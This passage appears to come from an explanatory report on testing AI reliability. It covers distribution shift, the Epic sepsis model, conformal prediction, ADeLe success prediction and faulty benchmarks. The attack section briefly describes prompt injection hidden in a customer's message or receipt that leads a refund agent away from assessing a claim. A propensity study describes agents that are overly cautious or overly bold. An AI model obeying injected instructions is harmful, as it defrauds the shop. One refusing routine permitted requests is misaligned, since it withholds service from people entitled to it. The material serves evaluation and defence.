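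The relationship can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that when training data are noisy and contain irrelevant features, models with higher scores on familiar data can do worse on new data. A hospital can't tell from the familiar test which of these situations it is in, so it needs to test the model on some of its own slides.

### How fast performance falls

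Lohn altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening or covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each, and tested how well five standard image networks from the mid-2010s classified them. Their performance declined gradually as the alterations got stronger. A brittle system works well within certain limits and breaks readily beyond them, so Lohn argued that these networks were less brittle than their reputation suggested.

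Many small patches, like falling snow, hurt the networks' performance more than one large patch covering the same area. Two of the networks performed relatively well under changes in brightness and two others under noise, so the best network for a camera used at dusk could be a poor choice for a cheap, noisy sensor.

Lohn also reviewed results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, which are useful because people had transcribed the same recordings:

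| Recordings | Words the system got wrong | Words people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly read newspaper text (1992 test) | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| European accents | 18.4% | 12.8% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |

The system made the most errors on recordings with Indian accents, but the last column shows that people found those recordings just as hard. Background noise is a clearer weakness, since the system made almost twice as many errors as people did on noisy recordings.

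A gradual decline in average accuracy can hide sudden failures. The system gets each picture right until the blur reaches a particular strength, and the average falls smoothly because that strength differs between pictures. Someone relying on one camera could still see a sudden failure. Many real changes, such as moving the system to a new hospital, also don't vary by degree the way blur does.

Lohn suggests sorting inputs by how unfamiliar they are, then estimating how often each level will occur and how well the system performs at that level. For the refund agent, 90% of requests might be familiar, with a 1% error rate; 9% somewhat unfamiliar, with a 3% error rate; and 1% very unfamiliar, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate would be about 1.4%, over a third higher than on familiar requests. The weak point is the estimate that 1% of requests will be very unfamiliar, because the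 shop has to guess how often it will get requests unlike any it has seen.

### Newer models

Today's language models first learn from so much text, in a stage called pretraining, that fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) accepts that pretraining at this scale has generally improved robustness, but describes modern language models as still vulnerable to many of the shifts in real products.

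Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how the requests people send to a chatbot change. They used real requests from April 2023 to May 2024 and set up 192 shifts between periods, groups of users or places. For each shift, they trained one model on requests from before the shift and another on requests like those in the test. GPT-4o judged which model answered better. The model trained on requests from before the shift lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between groups of users.

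The 73% figure doesn't measure errors or a fall in accuracy, because a model can give a good answer and still lose to a better-prepared rival. If heavy users send many nearly identical requests, the rival's training data may also have included near copies of the test questions. The study is good evidence that a small model trained on one group's requests serves other groups less well than it could. Seegmiller and Preum trained only small models, so it is weak evidence about the largest ones.

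The choice of measure can also make a decline look smaller. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text. The detectors did worse on unfamiliar topics, and on text collections that could differ in both topic and the model that wrote the text. Training on several collections together didn't fully solve the problem. The decline looked much less severe in a score that covers all possible cut-offs for flagging a text than at a fixed cut-off. A school that uses such a detector has to pick one cut-off, so it needs the fixed cut-off result.

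A robust system must also change its answer when a small difference matters. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that handle both pictures and text, describes tests that swap the colours of two objects or edit a number in a chart. These edits change the correct answer, but the model's answer often stays the same. The shop could run a similar test by taking a request the agent approves and moving the purchase date to one day outside the returns period.

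### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can make organs fail, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it with little outside testing.

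Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large outside test in 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the model's scores with whether each patient developed sepsis. They excluded scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in, since an early warning has little value by then.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figure as 0.76 to 0.83 and the measured one as 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, the results were:

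| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients it did find, only 183 didn't get antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

Overall accuracy would have been misleading here. A program that never raised an alert would have missed every case of sepsis, yet it would have been correct for about 93% of these stays, compared with 80% for the model.

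Singh traced the gap between the claimed and measured figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whose hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. The Michigan patients also came from a different hospital and later years, so the gap also reflects a distribution shift, which the study couldn't separate from the change in definition. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

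Later work supports his explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. It had learned to rely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much like the shortcuts described earlier. Its performance also varied greatly by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

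In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems over 227,091 encounters. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and was higher at every site. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive too many alerts.

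Some of the improvement may come from retraining, which makes the training data more like the hospital's own patients. Retraining reduces the distribution shift but doesn't show that the model can withstand one. All four sites had retrained the model, so Wong and colleagues couldn't say how it would have performed without retraining. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model has no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

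The model was already sending alerts at these sites. The alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated, and so which patients were counted as having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem at another hospital group by recording the scores without showing them to anyone. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases.

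The average is higher because 68% of the encounters were with people the emergency department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. Ranking a seriously ill patient above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, and it raises the overall AUC. Doctors on a ward need a ranking of patients who are all ill enough to be there, which is harder to produce. The AUC again depended on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions.

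By August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Does robustness to one change carry over to others?

An experiment by Stanford researchers, described by CSET, gives little support for assuming that a model made robust to one change, such as fog, can also cope with another, such as a new camera. The researchers evaluated more than 500 image models on wildlife, cancer and satellite pictures, using five measures: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of very unfamiliar data, calibration, and resistance to pictures altered by an attacker.

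*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that almost every change to the training improved only one of its five measures. For example, adding edited copies of the training pictures affected accuracy on slightly different data but didn't clearly improve calibration or the recognition of unfamiliar pictures. The paper calls the measures largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset.

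Pretraining helped more broadly. It raised a combined score by over 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. More training data and combining several models also brought broad gains in the paper's tests. But current language models already use pretraining, so developers can't rely on adding it for the same gain. The Princeton agents are much newer but were still uneven, and most handled mild tool faults better than reworded instructions.

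CSET concludes that regulators shouldn't look for a single test of reliability. It also warns that aspects of performance nobody has measured, including performance in real use, may not improve along with the ones developers work on. So a good result in one row of the test table isn't a reason for the shop to skip another.

### Why attack needs a different measure

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find by choosing inputs deliberately. Consider an image classifier that correctly classifies 99.9% of slightly altered versions of a photograph. A tester who tries 100 random versions has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but an attacker only has to find one version in the remaining 0.1%.

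A test of robustness to attack therefore measures the system's performance on the worst permitted input, where "permitted" means within the attacker's assumed abilities. For example, a dishonest customer can write any message to the refund agent but can't edit the order database. The score is the share of test cases that the system gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. The photograph counts as a failure, even though the classifier is right about nearly all its versions.

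An attack that rarely works is still dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If it works 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it works at least once in 100 independent tries, since the chance of 100 failures is 37%, as calculated earlier. Under the rule of three, 300 failed attempts by testers would only just rule out a 1% success rate, and only if the testers chose attempts in the same way as the attacker. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 tries to about 10%, but an attacker with 1,000 tries still has a 63% chance. Limiting how often each customer can try therefore helps, unless customers can open new accounts. Real attempts also aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures.

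Lohn points out that natural changes are easier to deal with than attacks, since snow doesn't adapt to defeat a camera. He also notes that anyone can drain a car's brake fluid, yet we don't call cars brittle. We rely partly on the law to deter such attacks. This reasoning is fair for cars but less reassuring for an online shop, whose attackers may be anonymous, abroad and using software to make thousands of attempts.

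The two kinds of attack that come up most often are adversarial examples and prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, as with the handwritten sentence in the first section. According to Higham, all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible to adversarial examples. A prompt injection could reach the refund agent as hidden instructions in a customer's message or an attached receipt, like those in the payroll email. An adversarial example might make the agent misread the amount on the receipt, while an injection could make it stop assessing the claim and do something else.

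Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence* (Bungert, Higham and Thesing, 2026) quotes an international report's conclusion that attacks and defences have both advanced "without a clear winner".

A successful attack in testing proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may reflect the testers' lack of skill as much as the system's strength. A useful report therefore states who attacked, for how long, what they knew about the system and what would have counted as success. For example, "two experienced testers with full access failed to break the agent in three weeks" is much better evidence than "the agent passed security testing".

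### What formal guarantees cover

Mathematics can sometimes replace the search for a worst input. Bungert and colleagues describe robustness verification as guaranteeing that a system classifies every input from a given region correctly. The region might be every picture in which each pixel is at most one shade lighter or darker than in an original. For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the region would contain 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, too many to test. Verification software instead works out the range of outputs the network could produce across the region. If the correct label scores highest throughout that range, the network classifies every picture in the region correctly.

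A mathematical guarantee is stronger than any number of tests, but it covers only the picture, size of change and version of the network for which it was proved. It wouldn't extend to the same object seen from another angle, or to images from a scanner in a new hospital. The calculations also become harder as networks grow, and a method that simplifies them may fail to prove a guarantee that is true.

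Choosing the region to verify is an additional problem for language systems. Software represents sentences as lists of numbers, and sentences with similar numbers can have different meanings. A region around "I returned the shoes" might include "I never returned the shoes" and leave out "The trainers are back with you". Bungert and colleagues describe work on measuring the mismatch between the verified region and the meanings of the sentences in it.

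One theoretical result shows that, for any fixed design of a common type of network, there is a set of training data on which no network of that design can be both accurate and stable, even though a larger network could be. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it doesn't rule out accurate and stable networks for ordinary tasks. But it does mean that no design chosen in advance can guarantee both properties for every task.

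The shop can't get this kind of guarantee for everything a customer might write, but it can get one for the payment system. The $500 cap applies to every message, including hostile ones, as long as the payment system's code is correct and the agent has no other way to send money. The cap doesn't stop a fraudster from getting a smaller amount, such as $499.

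## Finding the cases a system can be trusted with

The $500 cap limits the cost of a single mistake, but an agent that gets one request in ten wrong still makes too many. At $200 per mistake, errors cost the shop an average of $20 per request, and the agent saves only $4. The shop could wait for a better agent, or find out which requests this one handles well and leave the rest to its staff.

### Sorting requests into kinds

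A kind of request is useful for this purpose if the shop can recognise it before the agent starts work, and if the agent's error rate is fairly even within it. Broad labels usually fail the second condition. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, though both test mathematical reasoning. Guessing which kinds are easy can't replace testing either, because in the 2024 study of 32 models, also led by Lexin Zhou, most models made mistakes even on the questions people found easiest.

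Suppose the shop wants good evidence of an error rate below 1%. It sorts its requests into six kinds and tests the agent on 700 of each:

| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Errors in 700 tests | Observed error rate | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened goods | 50% | 1 | 0.1% | Agent |
| Goods damaged in delivery | 20% | 2 | 0.3% | Agent |
| Late deliveries | 5% | 7 | 1% | Staff, for now |
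| Foreign currencies | 5% | 42 | 6% | Staff |
| Used goods | 15% | 301 | 43% | Staff |
| Gift returns | 5% | 420 | 60% | Staff |

This agent is wrong on about 10% of all requests. On the two kinds that pass, which make up 70% of requests, it is wrong about 0.2% of the time. The 95% upper limits on the error rate for those kinds are 0.7% and 0.9%. For late deliveries the limit is 1.9%, so the shop would need more tests to find out whether the agent is good enough.

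Checking 4,200 results at three minutes each takes 210 hours. Dividing the cases into finer kinds would require even more tests, but with coarser kinds, a group like the gift returns could go unnoticed.

The sorting can also go wrong. If 2% of the requests labelled "unopened goods" are really gift returns, they add 1.2 percentage points to the error rate for that kind, which alone exceeds the 1% limit. The shop should therefore draw its test requests for each kind from those the live sorting rule puts there, including any it missorts. It should also send any request that fits none of the kinds to staff. Otherwise, the agent will handle requests it hasn't been tested on, such as the first return of a new product.

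### Kinds that pass by luck

Suppose a shop splits its requests into 40 kinds, tests its agent 30 times on each, and trusts it with the kinds where it made no errors. If the agent's true error rate is 5% on every kind, the chance of 30 correct results in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so about eight or nine of the 40 kinds would show no errors by chance.

Together, those kinds of cases have about 260 tests without a failure, but their error rate in live use will be 5%. The rule of three, which would put the rate below about 1.2%, doesn't apply here because the shop picked these kinds for their lack of failures.

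The shop can catch its mistake by retesting the chosen kinds on fresh requests. If the true error rate is 5%, 300 fresh requests would produce about 15 errors. If the shop then dropped the kinds in which those errors happened to fall, it would again be choosing by luck, and would need a third set of requests to check the new choice.

The shop could instead make the first test strict enough to account for the chance that any of the 40 kinds passes by luck. Dividing the usual 5% by 40 and solving (1 − 0.01)ⁿ = 0.05/40 gives about 665 tests without an error for each kind, or 26,600 in all. Choosing on 1,200 tests and confirming on 300 takes far fewer tests, but 300 tests can check the chosen kinds only as a group.

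The same caution applies when the shop tries 20 sets of instructions, or 20 confidence thresholds, and keeps the one with the best result.

### Accepting only the confident cases

Sorting requests by kind suits an agent like System A, whose failures occur in recognisable kinds of request, but not System B, which has failures in every kind. The shop may still be able to separate B's good answers from its bad ones if each comes with a confidence score. The agent then handles only requests whose answers score above a threshold and passes the rest to staff. Researchers call this selective prediction and say that the system abstains on the cases it passes on.

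Suppose the agent would make 100 errors on 1,000 refund requests. With a certain threshold, the shop accepts the agent's decision on 700 requests, of which 7 are wrong. People decide the other 300, on which the agent would have made the remaining 93 errors.

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, here 70%. The error rate among accepted cases is 7 out of 700, or 1%, compared with 10% for all requests. A different threshold gives a different pair of numbers:

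| Requests accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Error rate among accepted | Savings minus cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | −$16,000 |
| 700 | 7 | 70% | 1% | $1,400 |
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% | $1,600 |
| 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% | $1,200 |

A graph can show coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among accepted cases on the vertical axis. At the far right, where the agent handles every case, the error rate is 10%. As the threshold rises and coverage shrinks, the error rate falls steeply, then levels off near zero. If the confidence scores were useless, it would stay at 10% at every level of coverage. With perfect scores, it would reach zero at 90% coverage, because the 100 errors would be the first cases excluded. In some real systems, the error rate rises again at the far left because a few of their most confident answers are wrong.

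The shop's net savings are highest at 50% coverage, even though the error rate at 70% looks low enough. Going from 500 requests to 700 adds 5 errors in 200 requests, an error rate of 2.5%. Those errors cost $1,000, while the extra requests save only $800. The shop should lower its threshold only while the next group of requests has an error rate below 2%, whatever the average error rate for all accepted requests.

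That average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 20 of the 700 accepted requests are gift returns, and 5 of the 7 errors are among them, a quarter of those customers get a wrong decision. The shop can prevent this by sorting requests by kind and setting a threshold for each kind.

### Why calibration isn't enough

An agent that reports 90% confidence on every request, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate the requests it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. Any confidence threshold would accept either all the requests or none of them.

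Now imagine an agent that reports 60% whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is terrible, but a threshold anywhere between the two numbers removes every error. A shop that only needs to sort requests would prefer this agent. (It couldn't use the raw scores to estimate the cost of errors, but it could correct them from past results.)

Sorting depends on discrimination, which is how often right answers score higher than wrong ones. Giving every answer the same score yields a discrimination of 0.5. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, leaving 7 errors in 700 in the refund example requires a discrimination of about 0.94. Recent agents can fall well short of that. In the Princeton tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a discrimination of 0.57 on GAIA.

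A model's own confidence also has a practical drawback, because the shop has to run the model to get it. Some methods even need the model's internal numbers, which the seller may not provide. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that such estimates are no better than those of a separate predictor that assesses the task from outside the model.

### Conformal prediction

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure for doing so that comes with a guarantee, and it works with any system that gives each possible answer a score. Say the refund agent assigns probabilities to four outcomes: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or ask for a photograph. The shop takes 999 past requests with known correct outcomes, none of which developers used to train the agent, and does the following:

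1. For each request, it subtracts the probability that the agent gave to the correct outcome from 1. The result is the shortfall.
2. It sorts the 999 shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the 950th, which might be 0.80.
3. For each new request, it lists every outcome whose shortfall would be 0.80 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 20%.

If the new request comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, the list will include the correct outcome at least 95% of the time. This is because the new request's shortfall is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 950. In general, with n past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the shortfall in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds regardless of how the agent works or how good its probabilities are. However, poor probabilities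 make the lists long, and a list of all four outcomes is no help even though it includes the correct one.

The agent can act when the list has one outcome and call a person when it has more. But the guarantee covers all requests together, so the error rate may be higher on the requests the agent handles. Out of 1,000 requests, the correct outcome may be missing from 50 lists. If 500 lists have a single outcome and all 50 misses are among them, the agent is wrong on 10% of the requests it handles. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each kind of request unless the shop repeats the procedure for each kind with enough past cases.

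Conformal risk control adapts the method to other losses. The shop decides what counts as a loss and the largest loss, B, that one request can cause. For each threshold, it adds up the losses on n past requests and checks whether

(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is now the average loss per request that it will tolerate. It uses the least strict threshold that passes. The expected loss on a new request is then at most α, provided that raising the threshold never increases the loss.

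If an accepted error counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, B is 1. The threshold with 7 errors in 1,000 requests gives (7 + 1)/1,001, or about 0.799%, so it just passes if the shop set α at 0.8% beforehand. This limits accepted errors to 0.8% of all requests, or about 1.1% of the 70% that the agent handles.

The shop can also measure the loss in dollars, but then the limit on expected loss depends on the cap on refunds. Seven errors cost $1,400. If no error can cost more than $1,000, the expected loss is at most ($1,400 + $1,000)/1,001, or about $2.40 per request, which is less than the $2.80 per request the agent saves at 70% coverage. If a single error could cost $50,000, the limit would be over $51 per request, and the guarantee would be useless.

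Both methods assume that future cases resemble past ones closely enough that nobody could tell from the cases alone which came first. Refund requests can violate this assumption. Suppose that, with the chosen threshold, the agent accepts and gets wrong 10% of gift returns and 0.3% of other requests. In October, when gift returns are 5% of requests, accepted errors are about 0.8% of the total. In January, when gift returns are 30%, they're about 3.2%, four times the promised limit. The guarantee can also fail after a model update or a change in returns policy, or when dishonest customers find a wording that makes the agent confident and wrong.

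### How ADeLe predicts success

An outside predictor estimates from the request alone whether the system will succeed. This helps with agents because the shop can divert a risky request before the agent acts. The most developed method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

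The method starts with written scales for 18 demands a task can make. Eleven are broad abilities, such as logical reasoning, finding relevant information, and working out what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge, from everyday matters to the natural sciences. The last two are how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for arithmetic. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

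GPT-4o, a language model, does the rating. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings of 900 items with those of five members of their team, after the five had settled their larger disagreements. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models answered them.

They used the answers to draw up an ability profile for each model. To measure ability in natural science, for example, they took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science, and plotted the model's success rate against the level of natural science demanded. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points and defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

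Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on questions of which it got 62% right. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability figures can therefore be compared across tests more reliably than averages can.

A model's ability score is a poor guide to what it can do unsupervised, because the model fails half the time on questions at that level. If a model with an ability of 4 succeeds on 88% of questions at level 3, the same curve gives a success rate of 98% at level 2 and 99% only at about level 1.7.

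The researchers predict whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly by using another model, which they call an assessor. They train one for each language model, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The assessor learns which combinations of a question's 18 ratings and guessing score go with failure, using questions where the language model's result is known. Given the ratings of a new question, it returns a probability of success. It doesn't use the ability profile, though people can use the profile to understand a prediction.

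### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. They compared ADeLe with two other predictors that worked directly from the text. One was a random forest that used an average of standard numerical codes for the words in a question. The other was a small Llama model that they trained to read the question and predict success. These are the discrimination figures, averaged over the 15 language models with more weight on the more accurate ones:

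| What the prediction is based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's average score, every time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The full text, read by a trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe only matches the trained Llama model, but once the ratings exist, its assessor trains in seconds on a laptop, while the Llama model takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor. ADeLe outperforms the Llama model as tasks become less familiar. The word codes predict worse than a coin toss on new benchmarks, presumably because words that went with failure in one benchmark go with success in another. ADeLe's calibration also holds up best. Its predicted probabilities are off by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks,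 compared with 4 and 12 for the trained Llama model.

The averages hide a difference that matters for newer systems. In the preprint's results, discrimination for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for o1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of training questions and a shortage of very hard ones. They plausibly expect a broader set of questions to fix much of the problem, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

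The bell curves from the refund example give a rough idea of whether a discrimination of 0.84 is good enough to act on. Accepting 700 of the 1,000 requests would let through about 23 errors instead of 7, and the shop would lose money. It would do best to accept only about 28% of requests, or about 9% if the discrimination were 0.75. A predictor of this quality is more useful where errors do less harm, or for choosing which of two models should get a task.

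The test questions were also tidier than most real work. The researchers chose tasks with one clear answer, then discarded about 27% of the questions because they seemed ambiguous or wrongly marked, or because two automatic graders disagreed on them. This was reasonable, since a wrong mark makes any predictor look worse than it is. But a shop can't discard its ambiguous requests, and a predictor may do worse on them.

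### Later versions and outside tests

The language models in the ADeLe tests date from early 2025 or before, and none of them worked as an agent. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since, and asks other researchers to help build newer versions of ADeLe. The team also says that task length, which METR uses to measure progress, resembles one of ADeLe's 18 demands, and argues that a single measure can't predict success as well as several. The shop's returns fit that argument, since gift returns fail more often than returns of unopened goods even when both are short. But 18 demands may be more than necessary, since the preprint reports nearly the same accuracy with the six most useful ones.

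The levels were also rather rough. Zhou and colleagues designed each step up a scale to mean that about a tenth as many people could do the task, but treated this as a rule of thumb. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the levels more rigorous, using records of how people did on each question and a language model to help estimate how the whole world's population would do.

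Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a study by some of the ADeLe researchers, add tendencies to abilities. One of the four tendencies they measure is how readily a model pronounces on things it doesn't know, which bears directly on abstention. More ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. A very cautious refund agent passes easy requests to staff, and a very bold one decides requests without the evidence it needs. The researchers therefore give each task a band, from l to u, in which a model with tendency θ should succeed:

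P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, so that too much is never a problem, the formula becomes the usual one for an ability.

The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a tendency, and gave them questions easy enough that ability wouldn't decide the result. A tendency measured on one test predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone. Because the researchers exaggerated the tendencies, the gain from measuring a model's ordinary level of caution may be smaller. In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extended the approach to 28 tendencies. So far, it checks only whether a rater recovers the band that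 each question was written to have. For 83% of questions, the rater placed both ends of the band within one level of where they were meant to be.

Evidence from other groups is thinner. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used 16 of the ADeLe scales to pick a small, varied sample from a benchmark and estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark. With 0.25% of the questions on a well-known leaderboard, its estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. This suggests that the ratings capture something real about the questions, but it doesn't show that they predict single cases well, since errors on single cases can cancel out in a total.

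*Beyond the high score* (2025) applied a related method, with different demands, to a contest between AI agents that had to cooperate. Predictions based on the demands beat a simple average for most entries but were poor for several. The paper suggests that the demands may have missed what mattered for those entries, or that something else about the entries may have driven their scores. There still seems to be no outside test of how well ADeLe predicts individual successes by current agents.

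The refund shop may not need one. Its requests all fall into a few familiar types, where ADeLe had no advantage in discrimination over a predictor trained on the text. The shop could train a better-suited predictor on a few thousand of its own graded requests, along with simple facts such as the currency, the age of the order and whether the customer is the person who paid. ADeLe would have the advantage again if the shop started selling a new type of product and had no graded requests about it.

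## Judging claims that a capability is ready: demonstrations, benchmarks, trials and field records

Checking 4,200 test requests takes the shop 210 hours, so it can't do that for every agent on the market. To decide which agents are worth testing, it has to rely on other people's evidence, such as a seller's demonstration, a benchmark score or another company's experience.

### Six kinds of evidence

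| Evidence | What it can support | Question to ask | How it usually misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen demonstration | The system can do the task at least once | How many attempts did the developer make? | The audience sees only the successes |
| Public benchmark | How systems compare on a fixed set of tasks | Are the tasks sound and new to the system, and what software ran it? | The tasks are faulty, familiar or unlike the job |
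| Private test | An error rate on cases like those in the test | Who chose the cases, and who marked them? | The seller picks easy cases or marks generously |
| Pilot | The system works with real users and tools for a while | Who took part, and how often did staff step in? | Staff watch a pilot more closely than normal service |
| Controlled trial | The system does better or worse than the alternative | Which outcome did the researchers measure? | The tasks are narrow, or the version is out of date |
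| Field record with exposure | A failure rate in actual use | Over how many miles or tasks, and who counts the failures? | Failures go unreported, or conditions change |

The table lists evidence roughly from weaker to stronger, but whether the evidence is about the right task often matters more than its place in the table. The shop would learn more about its error rate from 300 of its own requests than from a million refunds that the same agent handled for an airline. There is also no field record until somebody has used the system. No row in the table shows how well the agent would resist a determined fraudster.

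Demonstrations are weak evidence because the audience doesn't see the failed attempts. If each research paper an AI system writes has a 10% chance of acceptance at a conference, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that generating another paper costs little and that developers needn't disclose rejections. Acceptance is also partly luck. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

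A pilot can mislead even when everyone is honest. If the shop tries the agent for two weeks in October, it will see few of the gift returns that arrive in January. The shop could run a controlled trial by assigning each request at random to the agent or a clerk and having someone grade the decisions without knowing who made them. This would show whether the agent does better than the clerks on that month's requests.

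Even controlled trials can seem to contradict each other when the tasks differ. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers finished isolated programming tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI tools, and another in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. Most of these experiments tested earlier generations of tools, so neither result is strong evidence about current tools.

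### Faulty tasks and different set-ups

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software. An AI system edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it has fixed the problem. Developers cited scores on it for years as evidence of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

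That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so they could pass by reproducing a published fix. Faulty tests make scores too low and familiar problems make them too high, both by unknown amounts. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

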